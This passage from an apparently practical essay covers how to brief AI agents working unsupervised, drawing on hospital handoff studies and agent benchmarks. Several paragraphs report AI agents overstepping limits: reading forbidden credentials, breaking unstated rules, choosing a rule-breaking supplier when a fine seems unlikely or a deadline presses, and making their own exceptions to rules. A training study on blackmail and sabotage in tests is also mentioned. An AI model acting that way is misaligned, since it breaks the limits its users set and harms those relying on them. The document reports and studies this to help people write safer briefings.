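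On average, success fell to about 50 percent with one fact missing and 39 percent with two. Letting the agent ask questions raised it to just over 70 percent in both cases. So questions recovered much of the loss but not all, even with a user who was always available and knew the answer. A complete briefing matters more when the sender is asleep and can't answer.

These numbers measure the effect of omitting important facts rather than random ones. For half of the MCP-Atlas tasks, the researchers chose ones that agents had failed in every trial without the missing information. The 38 tasks with one missing fact were also different from the 62 with two, so the drop from 50 to 39 percent only roughly measures the effect of omitting a second fact. The table counts a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeded, so someone who runs a job once overnight would see more failures.

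No kind of information mattered most on all three benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, success was between 31 and 49 percent when goals, constraints or inputs were missing, but 75 percent or more when context was missing, though only 12 tasks lacked context. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, a missing goal lowered success the most, to between 57 and 64 percent. Success was 78 to 91 percent when an input was missing, probably because an agent can search the code for the right file. On the third benchmark, set in a simulated software company, agents did better when constraints were missing than when goals or inputs were. A sender therefore can't decide what to include by category alone.

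Some deletions caused a different kind of failure because the instruction they left was still complete. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent can carry it out perfectly. Pu and colleagues removed such cases from the benchmark because they had become new tasks. In ordinary work they are among the most troublesome, since neither the agent nor its output gives any sign that something is missing.

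### Whether vague wording is worse than none

Pu and colleagues also tried replacing facts with vague phrases. In one task, the full briefing asked for a spreadsheet header in sky blue and gave the exact colour code. Other versions used a vague reference ("a specific shade of blue") or a generic phrase ("an appropriate color"), or left the fact out and asked only for a change of background colour. Across 233 altered versions of the simulated-company tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19.2 percent with a vague reference, 27.5 percent with a generic phrase and 29.6 percent with the fact missing.

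Their explanation is that a phrase such as "the file" sounds definite, so the agent picks a file and carries on, whereas it is more likely to notice when the information is missing entirely. Doctors can be misled in the same way. In the 2006 recordings, one sender told the receiver that if a patient's anxiety seemed more like alcohol withdrawal, "please feel free to treat that as such". The written sheet did not mention the patient's drinking, and the remark sounded like an observation rather than a request to check. The patient went untreated for several hours and then deteriorated sharply.

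A larger experiment with newer models found the opposite. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either vague or missing. (Their "context" includes what Pu and colleagues call input.) They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the programs that run a model and give it tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the averages in percent.

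| Briefing | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal vague | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context vague | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraint vague | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse with missing information than with vague information in every case, partly because nobody answered their questions and an agent that stopped to ask counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete briefing. By this estimate, agents did better with a missing goal than with a vague one (36.6 percent against 31.6), but still did worse when context or constraints were missing than when they were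 vague. The result for goals fits the idea that a gap is easier to notice than a vague phrase, though noticing it only helps if somebody answers the agent's question.

The two experiments also define vagueness differently. In *AM-Bench*, a vague version often still contained a clue, such as a list of possible sources or a loosely worded restriction, and an agent could sometimes use it to choose correctly. Pu and colleagues' vague phrases contained very few clues, and their comparison covers just one model and 13 underlying tasks. The results of Huang and colleagues are closer to the situation of an agent working alone overnight, and they give no reason to leave something out in the hope that the agent will notice.

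Both experiments favour giving the exact value. If the sender doesn't know it, the briefing can say so and explain what to do about it, for example "I haven't decided which address to keep, so keep both and mark the record". Neither experiment tested this approach, but it avoids both falsely implying a definite answer and saying nothing.

The bottom row of the table matters most for unsupervised work. Without the constraints, agents finished slightly more often than with a complete briefing, but every finished job broke a rule. The violation rate is this high partly because the researchers placed tempting but forbidden tools within reach, and an agent can obey an unstated rule only by luck. In one task, an agent could set a folder's permissions correctly and still fail because it had read a protected source of credentials along the way. But a sender who forgets to mention a rule is in the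 same position. The work looks finished, and the violation may be visible only in a log that nobody reads.

Agents rarely asked about missing constraints, so answering their questions would have raised the success rate by only about 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use, then the required result, and then the inputs. Missing or vague context also raised the average run from 107,000 tokens to between 166,000 and 181,000, perhaps because the agents spent time finding and comparing possible sources.

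The two models that did best on complete briefings, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the worst average results of the five when information was vague or missing. The experiment did not include GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers used only to polish their text, so the results can't show whether the most recent models do better. Each run was also limited to five minutes, and a longer run would give an agent more time both to find missing information and to build on a wrong guess.

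### Ranking what to include

Including everything in the briefing also causes problems. One of the Chicago interns complained that the written sheets held so much extra information that it was hard to see what was going on now. Agents can also lose track of what they have been told. *OSWorld 2.0 (2026)*, a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, reports that agents sometimes dropped explicit requirements, such as file formats and naming rules, and forgot information from early in the task. The sender therefore needs a way to decide which facts the briefing must include and which it can leave out.

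Pu and colleagues used a simple score to decide which facts were worth deleting, and a sender can use the same score to decide which are worth including:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Each factor can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse, and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. Guessability is 0 if the agent has to be told the right value, 0.5 if it could find the value by looking around, and 1 if the value is obvious.

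Suppose someone wants an agent to merge duplicate customer records overnight, so that a customer who signed up twice has one record instead of two. The agent will work in a copy of the database, and at 08:00 a colleague will check a sample of the merges before applying them all to the live database. A missed duplicate is a small nuisance, but a wrong merge could show one customer another customer's invoices. The sender has six facts in mind.

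| Candidate fact | Kind | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two records belong to the same customer only if both the email address and the phone number match | Context | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do not touch customers with an open billing dispute | Constraint | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work in tonight's copy of the database, not the live one | Input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Save a list of all merges with both original record numbers | Goal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
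| If two postal addresses differ, keep the one that the customer confirmed last | Constraint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The database runs on PostgreSQL | Context | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The matching rule ranks highest because the agent would otherwise have to invent one. It could reasonably choose to match on name and address, which would merge a father and son who share both. The rule about disputes also scores 1, because the agent can see which customers have a dispute but can't learn from the database that it should leave them alone.

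The list of merges gets 0.5 for criticality because the colleague could still work out what had changed by comparing the two databases, though it would take most of the morning. The address rule gets the lowest score above zero because keeping the most recent address is a common default, so the agent has a fair chance of choosing it without being told, and an old address is easy to correct. The last fact, that the database runs on PostgreSQL, scores zero even though the agent could not do the job without it, because PostgreSQL is widely used and the agent will identify it as soon as it connects.

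If guessability is the probability that the agent fills the gap correctly, and criticality is the loss when it doesn't, then the priority score is the expected loss from leaving the fact out. The three-level scale is too coarse for some facts because criticality stops at 1, which means that the task fails, and some mistakes are much worse than that. The choice of database and the list of merges both score 0.5, but a mistake about the database alters live customer records before anyone has checked them, while a mistake about the merges takes up a colleague's morning. If the sender considers damage to the live records 20 times as bad as an ordinary failure, the priority of the database choice becomes 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10, and it moves to the top of the list.

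Guessability is the harder of the two to judge, because the answer seems obvious to a sender who already knows it. Rattray's residents show how easily people act on untested assumptions about what the receiver knows. The safest check is to leave the fact out and see what happens. For the customer records, the sender could give the agent 100 records without the address rule and look at which addresses it keeps. In a larger test of this kind, Pu and colleagues used the scores and other information about each task to pick out facts that seemed important, then ran an agent on 233 versions of the simulated-company tasks with those facts missing. The agent failed every attempt on 146 versions but succeeded at least once on 69. Pu and colleagues did not report the same test for facts with low scores, so it is unclear how well the score separates facts that matter from facts that don't.

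The sender hardly needs to score six facts, because the first five fit in a short paragraph. With sixty facts, the ranking is more useful because it shows what to put near the top, what to check twice and what to cut. The sentence about what a wrong merge would do should come before all the facts, as the equivalent of illness severity in a clinical handoff. The scores help the sender decide whether to state each rule, and they don't depend on the agent knowing why the rule exists.

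### What belongs in the context file

Some of these facts would apply just as well to next week's job and could go in the context file, which the agent reads before every task. The experiments give little support for adding a description of the whole project to that file.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a study from ETH Zurich, tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known software projects and 138 from 12 less familiar ones. The agents worked without a context file, with one written by a language model and, on the less familiar projects, with the developers' own. Compared with no file, the generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The increase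 in cost was clearer, at 20 to 23 percent per task for generated files and up to 19 percent for the developers' files.

The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Project overviews did not help. Eight of the 12 developers' files had one, as did nearly all the generated files for three of the four models, but agents took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as they did without a context file. One model took more steps, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it, although the text was already in its context window.

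*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested the question again with two newer agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs without a context file and 55.6 percent with one. Codex passed 58.8 percent without and 56.9 percent with. Letting the agents look up project notes when they needed them made no clear difference either. With only 17 tasks from three projects, the experiment rules out a dramatic benefit but could have missed a smaller, useful one. Khatri calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take at least 120 tasks.

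Khatri also looked at four near misses, where the agent's code failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one case, the software needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent made it retry after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. It could equally be a gap in the briefing, because one sentence about when to renew the token would probably have led the agent to the right design. But that sentence would apply to only one task, so nobody would have thought to put it in a file meant for the whole project.

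These results are compatible with the deletion experiments, where one missing fact halved the success rate, because the agents started with different information. For the 138 less familiar tasks, the ETH researchers gave the agents detailed descriptions that spelled out the expected behaviour, and most of what the context files added was also in the code. The added facts therefore had a guessability close to 1 in the priority score. Together, the two sets of results suggest that information helps when the agent needs it and can't get it any other way, and that repeating what it can easily find mostly adds cost.

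One kind of entry, a warning about slow tests, did seem to help. In one of Khatri's three projects, the context file said that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole set an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and average running time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The result comes from an unplanned analysis of five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. But it makes sense, because an agent can discover that the tests are slow only by waiting for them.

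Both experiments count a task as successful if the code passes its tests, so their success rates may not reflect whether an agent followed a project's rules about naming, documentation or which libraries to avoid. Context files often contain such rules, and the evidence that agents follow written instructions suggests that a context file is a good place for them. The ETH researchers recommend limiting the file to specific requirements that are not already in the project's documentation. More generally, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 accounts from practitioners, finds that an improvement in one part of an agent system often fails to improve the final result, so an agent can read and obey a context file without producing better work.

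A reasonable test for each entry is whether it applies to most tasks in the project and whether an agent without it would get something wrong or waste a lot of time. "Run the short tests first, because the full set takes 20 minutes" passes, but "The source code is in the folder called src" does not. A generated summary of the project also fails, because the agent has to read it on every task, even though it takes the author no effort to produce.

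### Entries that go out of date

People write a context file once and keep using it, so it is more likely than a briefing to go out of date. Written sign-out sheets in hospitals have the same problem. In the 2006 recordings, the spoken handoffs varied a good deal over the course of a day, but the sheets passed from one doctor to the next and stayed much the same. The Chicago researchers point out that a patient's situation changes daily, so doctors must constantly update the sheet to keep it correct. Otherwise, it describes the patient as he was on admission.

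Walsh's *How to improve care transition safety* quotes the handoff researcher Vineet Arora, who recommends putting the current diagnosis at the front of the sheet and showing when someone last updated it. Arora gives the example of a patient who has a stroke on the fourth day of a hospital stay, and says the stroke should not be buried in the notes. Relias Media's *Is Written Sign-Out Sufficient for Attending Hospitalists?* describes a study that scored written sheets out of four, with one point for an update within the past 24 hours.

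An outdated context file could do more harm than an outdated sign-out sheet. A doctor who reads that a patient is on two litres of oxygen can look at the patient and see that it is now five. An agent can check some entries against the project, but it often has no reason to, and the evidence from ETH Zurich is that agents follow the file. If the developers cut their test time from 20 minutes to two but forget to remove the warning about slow tests, agents may keep avoiding the full set for months. This is an inference from how closely agents follow current entries, since none of these experiments measured the harm from outdated ones.

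These remedies are easy to apply to a context file. Each entry can have a date and a named owner. Where the project already has an authoritative source, such as a settings file, the context file can point to it instead of copying it, so there is only one version to maintain. When an agent makes a mistake because of an old entry, the fix should include deleting the entry as well as correcting the agent's work, or the next run may repeat the mistake.

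For the customer records, the matching rule and the address rule belong in the context file if the company uses them in every job that involves customer data. The rule about billing disputes probably belongs there too, but it is important enough to repeat in the briefing, because agents sometimes lose track of instructions during long tasks. The list of merges is specific to this job and belongs only in the briefing. Neither needs to mention PostgreSQL. The location of tonight's copy must stay out of the context file, because there will be a newer copy by the following week, and an agent that follows the old entry will merge records that nobody uses any more.

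## Giving reasons as well as a task list

The sender of the customer-records job could state every rule correctly without explaining any of them. That may be enough if the night goes as expected, but if it doesn't, the agent has to guess what the rules were for. Doctors also leave each other to guess the reasons for instructions, usually without realising it.

### What the interns thought they had explained

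*Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) is a study of paediatric interns at the University of Chicago. After an intern handed over at the end of a night on call, the researchers asked that intern which pieces of information the incoming intern would name as most important for each patient, and why each one mattered. They then asked the incoming intern the same questions. Both could look at the written handoff while answering. The 52 interviews covered 72 patients.

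The sender failed to convey the most important piece of information 60 percent of the time, although they believed they had conveyed it. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60 percent of the items, such as why a patient was on a particular drug or why someone should contact the family's usual doctor, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010). Yet both sides rated their handoffs highly. Conditions were also better than in most hospitals, with 10 to 15 minutes for each handoff, a dedicated room and supervision by more experienced doctors.

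Tasks got across 65 percent of the time and anticipatory guidance, such as if-then advice, 69 percent. Background knowledge got across only 38 percent of the time.

These figures come from comparing two people's lists of what mattered. Some of the incoming interns may have known the fact but ranked something else higher. That would still be a problem if the sender wanted the receiver to watch for one thing in particular, but a less serious one than never hearing about it. The study also took place in one hospital and did not track patient outcomes.

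Chang and colleagues explain the result with a finding from psychology that speakers overestimate how much a listener understands because they judge the message from their own point of view. A doctor who saw a child nearly stop breathing on Tuesday means "keep an eye on her oxygen" as a serious warning, but it sounds routine to a colleague who was off that day. The doctor can't easily notice the difference, because the words bring Tuesday to mind. Boaz Keysar, the psychologist on the team, told UChicago Medicine that high stakes increase such misunderstandings, contrary to what people might expect. The study had no low-stakes group, so it supports only the claim that high stakes don't prevent them.

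Someone briefing an agent can make the same mistake when a reason seems too obvious to write down. Background knowledge got across worst in the interns' study, and most reasons are background knowledge, so it probably helps to attach each reason to a task, as in "Check the potassium at 21:00, because the new water tablet may be lowering it." The study did not test this.

### What a purpose adds when plans change

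Suppose the day doctor says, "Don't give him his blood thinner tonight." Later, the night doctor hears that the patient's lumbar puncture, planned for the morning, has been cancelled. If the drug was being withheld because of the puncture, the night doctor should now consider giving it. If it was being withheld because the patient bled that afternoon, the cancellation changes nothing. The night doctor needs to know the reason to respond correctly, and the day doctor could have added it in five words.

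The US Army has tried to deal with this problem in its written orders. Since 1982 its doctrine has included "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about. Subordinates are supposed to rely on it when the plan no longer fits. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether subordinates can do this. Four battalion commanders each wrote orders for a defensive operation, including a statement of intent, and passed them to four company commanders. Each company commander then faced two surprises. In one, the company could not carry out its assigned task but could still serve the battalion's aim. In the other, it had finished easily and had to decide what to do next.

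The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of the 32 cases. Three of the 17 matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. In another three, the response differed substantially from what the battalion commander would have done, but he accepted it as broadly right. Excluding those six leaves 11 of 32, or 34 percent. Officers who had served together longer, up to 21 months, did not clearly do better.

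Company commanders whose decisions matched had referred to the statement of intent, and most of those whose decisions didn't match had not. This is encouraging, but more capable officers may be better both at using the statement and at making matching decisions. Everyone received a statement, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without one. It does show that a receiver can misunderstand the purpose even when it is written down.

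Some statements of intent hardly mention a purpose. One brigade commander, proud of his clear orders, wrote a long statement that mostly told units where to attack. When a subordinate asked what his unit's mission really was, the commander named the one thing that had to go right and said that another force could not get through without it. This short answer was more useful than the statement because in it the commander explained what depended on the job.

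The organisational theorist Karl Weick suggested a five-line script for giving directions, which the psychologist Gary Klein turned into the acronym STICC. *How to set a task in a complex work environment*, a post by the business-storytelling consultancy Anecdote, explains the parts. The table applies them to the customer records.

| Part | What the sender explains | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
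| Situation | What we are facing | Many customers signed up twice, and support staff keep opening the wrong record. |
| Task | What to do | Merge the duplicates in tonight's copy of the database. |
| Intent | Why | Staff should see a customer's whole history in one place, and never anyone else's. |
| Concerns | What to watch for | Family members often share a phone number or an email address. |
| Calibration | An invitation to respond | Raise any questions before you start. |

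I-PASS and SBAR have no heading for the purpose of the work. This is rarely a problem on a ward, where everyone knows the aim is to get the patient better. An agent can't take the aim of a database job for granted in the same way, so "intent" is worth borrowing whichever structure the sender uses. Anecdote bases its recommendation of the script on practice and cites no trial of it.

### Whether a checklist can hold a story

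Hilligoss and Moffatt-Bruce would object to treating the reason as another checklist item. Their paper *The limits of checklists* (2014) distinguishes two modes of thinking. The paradigmatic mode sorts facts into categories and applies rules that hold in any context. The narrative mode arranges events in time and interprets each one by its place in the whole. A potassium level of 3.1 is low in the paradigmatic mode, but in the narrative mode it could be good news (it was 2.6 this morning and the treatment is working) or bad news (it was 3.9 and nobody knows why it is falling).

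They argue that handoffs rely heavily on narrative thinking, while most attempts to improve them assume paradigmatic thinking. They consider structured tools suitable for many activities, but much less useful when the receiver has to understand a complex situation and cope with ambiguity.

One reply is that a structured handoff can include a story. NACHC's *Teamstepps pocket guide* (2023), a teamwork guide for US health centres, sets out the I-PASS format, which has room for a story in the patient summary, next to the action list. A resident who follows the form properly therefore gives both, and the heading makes a tired resident less likely to skip the story.

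This answers the claim that structure and narrative are incompatible, but not the worry about how people fill in forms. A resident can still fill in "patient summary" with four diagnoses and a list of drugs. Observers in the hospital studies of I-PASS might not have noticed, because they mainly rated the separate parts, not whether the whole made sense as an account. On the other side, *The limits of checklists* is a theoretical argument and does not compare patients' outcomes after narrated and itemised handoffs. The sensible course is to keep the headings and write connected sentences under at least one of them.

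For the customer records, the story could be: "In May we merged on name and address. A father and son ended up sharing an account, and the son saw his father's invoices. We spent two days separating the records, and some customers no longer trust us." An agent can learn more from this than from "avoid wrong merges", because it can infer that households are the difficult case and that a missed duplicate is much better than a wrong merge. The story is short enough that a briefing has room for one or two like it, but not for the company's history.

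### Reasons in training and reasons in a briefing

The most striking results about giving reasons to AI models come from training, which, unlike a briefing, changes the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to stop a model from misbehaving in tests that tempted it into acts such as blackmail or sabotage. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

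A smaller experiment makes it less clear why this works. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to box its final answers to maths questions, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions. After training on examples alone, it did so 10.3 percent of the time. When each example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers, the figure was 94.5 percent. But with a filler sentence that never mentioned boxes, it was still 62.5 percent, which the researchers could not explain. The sentence about boxing was also closer to a statement of policy than a reason, since it did not say what the box was for.

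Neither experiment shows what happens when a sender adds reasons to a briefing. Training adjusts a model over thousands of examples, but an agent reads a briefing once, and reading it doesn't change the model. The sender has to rely on whatever ability to use reasons the model already has.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends explaining the reasons for instructions. For example, it suggests replacing "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. The model can then generalise from the explanation, and might also avoid tables and emoji, which the original rule didn't mention. This is a plausible account of how a reason helps, but it is advice rather than a measured result.

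Few experiments compare the same instruction with and without a reason. The most direct is *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), which varied the wording of rules in context files. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code complied with 78.0 percent of direct instructions without a reason and 77.2 percent with one, so the reason made no real difference. Claude Sonnet 5 complied more often without the reason, while the open model gpt-oss-120b, in one harness, complied more often with it. Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5 percent of the time however the rule was worded.

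The experiment measured whether agents did what the rule required. But reasons are supposed to help mainly in situations that the rule's author didn't foresee, where there may be no rule to follow. A fair test would give agents an instruction, change the circumstances as Shattuck and Woods did, and see whether the agents that knew the purpose adapted better. Until someone runs that test, the evidence suggests only that adding a reason won't reliably make an agent more obedient.

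### Whether the purpose could replace the details

If agents understood purposes well, a sender could state the goal and leave out most of the instructions. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who write tests for agents, similarly recommends brief instructions that state the final goal first and leave the method to the agent, on the grounds that an experienced engineer would understand what the test's author meant. It also warns that when an instruction allows several reasonable approaches, the checker must accept all of them or the author must tighten the wording.

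*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tested agents on tasks where the user knew only part of what the work required, and the agent could discover the rest from the code and from how the software behaved. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with the full one. Neither feedback on the consequences over four attempts nor having the agent plan first closed the gap.

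The experiment did not compare instructions with and without a stated purpose, so a good statement of intent might have recovered some of the loss. But the results show that agents often fail to work out what a user needs even when they have the evidence. *Good Benchmarks* is right about the method, which a capable agent can usually choose for itself, but requirements such as the matching rule still belong in the briefing.

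Purposes can also conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of delegation, proposes that the person delegating should state which purpose has priority and the limits of what the agent may do. For the customer records, one sentence is enough: "If you can't both finish and be sure of every merge, leave the job unfinished."

### Rules that someone can count

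A purpose describes an attitude as much as an action, and a model may not act on it even if the wording is clear. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited a GPT-4o agent that guided people through career reflections. They coded 17,930 conversation turns from two studies and compared the agent's behaviour with its instructions.

In the second study, the agent kept to its two-sentence limit in 72 percent of its replies. It was also told not to be overly agreeable, but it praised or reassured people in 51.7 percent of its turns, or about a third if brief openers such as "Great" are excluded. The instructions also asked for gently challenging questions, but the agent challenged people in 1.2 percent of its turns, compared with 1.1 percent in the first study, where nobody had asked for challenges.

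Nepal and colleagues conclude that the rules the agent followed could all be checked from the output. But the agent did not follow every checkable rule. The first study required at least 15 responses from the user per session, and only 7 percent of sessions reached that number. The first prompt also told the agent to ask one question at a time and gave the reason, to avoid overwhelming the user. The agent still asked several questions at once in 39 percent of its turns, compared with 42 percent under the second prompt. This is limited evidence because it concerns only one rule, but a clear instruction with a sensible reason seems to have had almost no effect here.

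This evidence should be applied to current agents with caution. GPT-4o is an old model, the task was conversation, and the participants changed between the studies along with the prompt. Firmer wording may also have helped with praise, which was at 84 percent in the first study. But the pattern fits newer work on coding agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined context files one instruction at a time and found that compliance splits into two groups, so an average for the whole file hides which instructions agents follow. It also found that many instructions differ in whether anyone can verify them.

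Nepal and colleagues suggest rewriting vague rules so that someone can count violations. "Don't be overly agreeable" becomes a limit of one approving phrase per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision. They claim only that someone will notice when an agent breaks the new rule, not that the agent will follow it more often. A sender can state both the purpose, such as "protect customers' privacy", and a rule the colleague can check at 08:00, such as "no merged record may contain two different dates of birth".

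### When the reason becomes an excuse

A reason also gives the agent grounds to decide that the rule doesn't apply. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked models whether people in short stories had broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog, which breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose. Someone else brings an unruly monkey, which breaks the purpose but not the wording. Across 13 models, both wording and purpose influenced the answers, much as they do for people.

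So a purpose can extend a rule to the monkey and relax it for the guide dog, and most people would want both. But an agent working overnight might decide that a forbidden database also deserves an exception, and nobody would be there to disagree. The study only had models judge other people's behaviour, so it doesn't show how often an agent would act on such an exception.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier for a company whose legal department had added an environmental rule to the instructions. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so following the rule cost $2,400. When the instructions said that the regulation required a certified supplier, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance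 fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4, while five models didn't change.

Compliance dropped because breaking the rule saves $2,400 and costs *p* × $2,400 on average, where *p* is the chance of a fine, so it pays whenever *p* is less than 1. Gemini 3 Flash went back to full compliance when the fine was large and likely. A fine only puts a price on breaking the rule, and an explanation of what the rule protects might not have the same effect. Still, a sender should be careful with reasons that quantify the consequences of breaking a rule. "Don't edit the log, because restoring it takes an hour" could lead an agent to conclude that losing an hour is acceptable.

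Reasons for haste had a worse effect. When the regulation was mentioned only as a fact and the fine was small and unlikely, an employee's appeal to a deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 percent or less. An instruction to obey the law regardless of what users asked helped some models, but only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely in those conditions. In 96 percent of violations, the agents mentioned the rule and recommended the uncertified supplier anyway. The tests were brief chats and didn't include the strongest current models, but the result is relevant because many briefings contain a deadline. If the sender explains that the merged records have to be ready by 08:00, the sender should also say that the deadline doesn't override the rules.

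### One instruction written three ways

The rule about billing disputes shows what each kind of wording leaves open. Suppose the agent finds two cases the sender didn't think of. One customer's dispute closed yesterday, but the company still owes a refund. Another customer has an open dispute and an empty duplicate record. The last two columns are guesses about how a sensible agent would respond, not test results.

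| Version | Wording | Dispute closed, refund unpaid | Open dispute, empty duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Do not merge records of customers with an open billing dispute. | Merges them, since the dispute is no longer open | Leaves them alone |
| Purpose | The finance team needs to see disputed accounts as they were when the customer complained. | Probably leaves them alone | May merge them, since nothing seems to be lost |
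| Both | Do not merge records of customers with an open billing dispute. The finance team needs to see those accounts as they were when the customer complained. If this reason seems to apply to other records, leave them alone too and list them. Do not use it to make exceptions. | Leaves them alone and lists them | Leaves them alone |

The third version lets the agent use the reason to extend the rule but not to relax it. This suits a rule where a wrong exception would do more damage than an unnecessary precaution, although wording alone can't make such a rule binding. The colleague can also check that the rule was followed by confirming that no merges involve a customer with an open dispute.

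When an instruction is a preference, the sender may want exceptions. "Keep the postal address that the customer confirmed last, because our letters keep going to old addresses" is a sensible default, but sometimes the latest address has no street or house number. The agent should then follow the reason rather than the rule, and the sender can add, "If the latest address is clearly unusable, keep the older one and list the customer."

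## Setting limits, stop conditions and if-then plans

The rules for the customer records cover cases that the sender expects. Overnight, the agent may also meet problems that were only possibilities when the sender left, and it may be able to take steps that should wait for someone's approval. Doctors prepare for possible problems with contingency plans, the if-then part of I-PASS. Steps that need approval call for a stop condition, which forbids an action until someone has met a requirement. Contingency plans get more attention in research on wards, and stop conditions in research on agents.

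### What night doctors get asked

In *Assessment of internal medicine trainee sign-out quality and utilization habits*, Fogerty, Rizzo and Horwitz (2013) had 21 interns at two hospitals log the questions they received overnight about other teams' patients. The interns logged 167 questions, mostly from nurses, and used the spoken or written handoff to answer 56 percent of them. They judged that the day team had anticipated 47 percent. That share fell significantly between the first weeks of the training year and the following March, despite several months of practice.

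A second study is closer to an agent's situation because the night doctors had only a written handoff. The day team had usually gone home before the night team arrived. *Effectiveness of written hospitalist sign‐outs in answering overnight inquiries* (2013) covers 124 inquiries to hospitalists, fully trained doctors who specialise in hospital patients, at Yale–New Haven Hospital. The doctors consulted the written sheet for 89 inquiries and found it sufficient by itself for 27 of them (30 percent).

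The hospitalists also recorded, for 119 inquiries, whether the day team had foreseen the event. The team had foreseen 17, and the hospitalists thought it could have foreseen another 47. Even a team that foresaw all of these would have covered only 64 of the 119, and the actual team foresaw about a quarter of those 64. The 47 may be too high, because an event looks more predictable to someone who knows it happened.

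Almost all the sheets scored three or four out of four for giving the diagnosis, the hospital course, the current condition and a recent update, but 72 percent contained no if-then advice and no tasks. Sheets with two or more such items were sufficient in three of five cases, compared with about a third of cases for sheets with none. But five cases are too few to rely on, and sheets with exactly one item did worst. The difference was also no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

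Doctors may plan ahead less than they think. In *Nighttime clinical encounters* (2015), a survey of 53 residents in San Antonio, 90 percent said they frequently or always gave conditional instructions. Only 21 percent said they regularly received a list of things not to do overnight, though 43 percent said they regularly gave one. These residents hand patients over to one another, so the figures for giving and receiving lists should be similar. Some senders probably think they have set a limit when the receiver has taken it as only a remark.

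Most questions that come up overnight don't need a plan. The San Antonio interns used the handoff sheet in 28 percent of 289 calls and relied on the nurse or the chart in nearly all of them. In *Answering questions on call* (2013), an observer followed paediatric interns in Boston through 260 questions. The interns drew on the handoff for 33 percent of the questions they answered and on general medical knowledge for 53 percent. Plans are therefore worth writing mainly for situations where the usual response would be wrong.

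### What goes into a contingency plan

Core IM's *Handoffs*, a podcast episode for doctors, recommends starting with what makes this patient different from others with the same symptom, and gives the example of two patients who might have chest pain overnight. It warns against the "chatbot version" of a plan, meaning generic advice. The warning applies even more to a briefing for an agent, which can produce generic advice itself.

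| Part of the plan | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| What is different | Disease in the main left heart artery, with an angiogram due tomorrow | Normal angiogram, severe anxiety |
| What to check | Go to the bedside and repeat the ECG and the blood test for heart damage. | If the pain is the same as before, there is no need to go. If it has changed, go and repeat both tests. |
| What to try | Turn the nitroglycerin drip up to its maximum. | Try a drug for anxiety or an antacid, then nitroglycerin. |
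| When to call cardiology | The pain continues despite the drip. | The pain now resembles angina, or either test has changed. |

"If he has chest pain, do an ECG" would be too little for the first patient and often unnecessary for the second.

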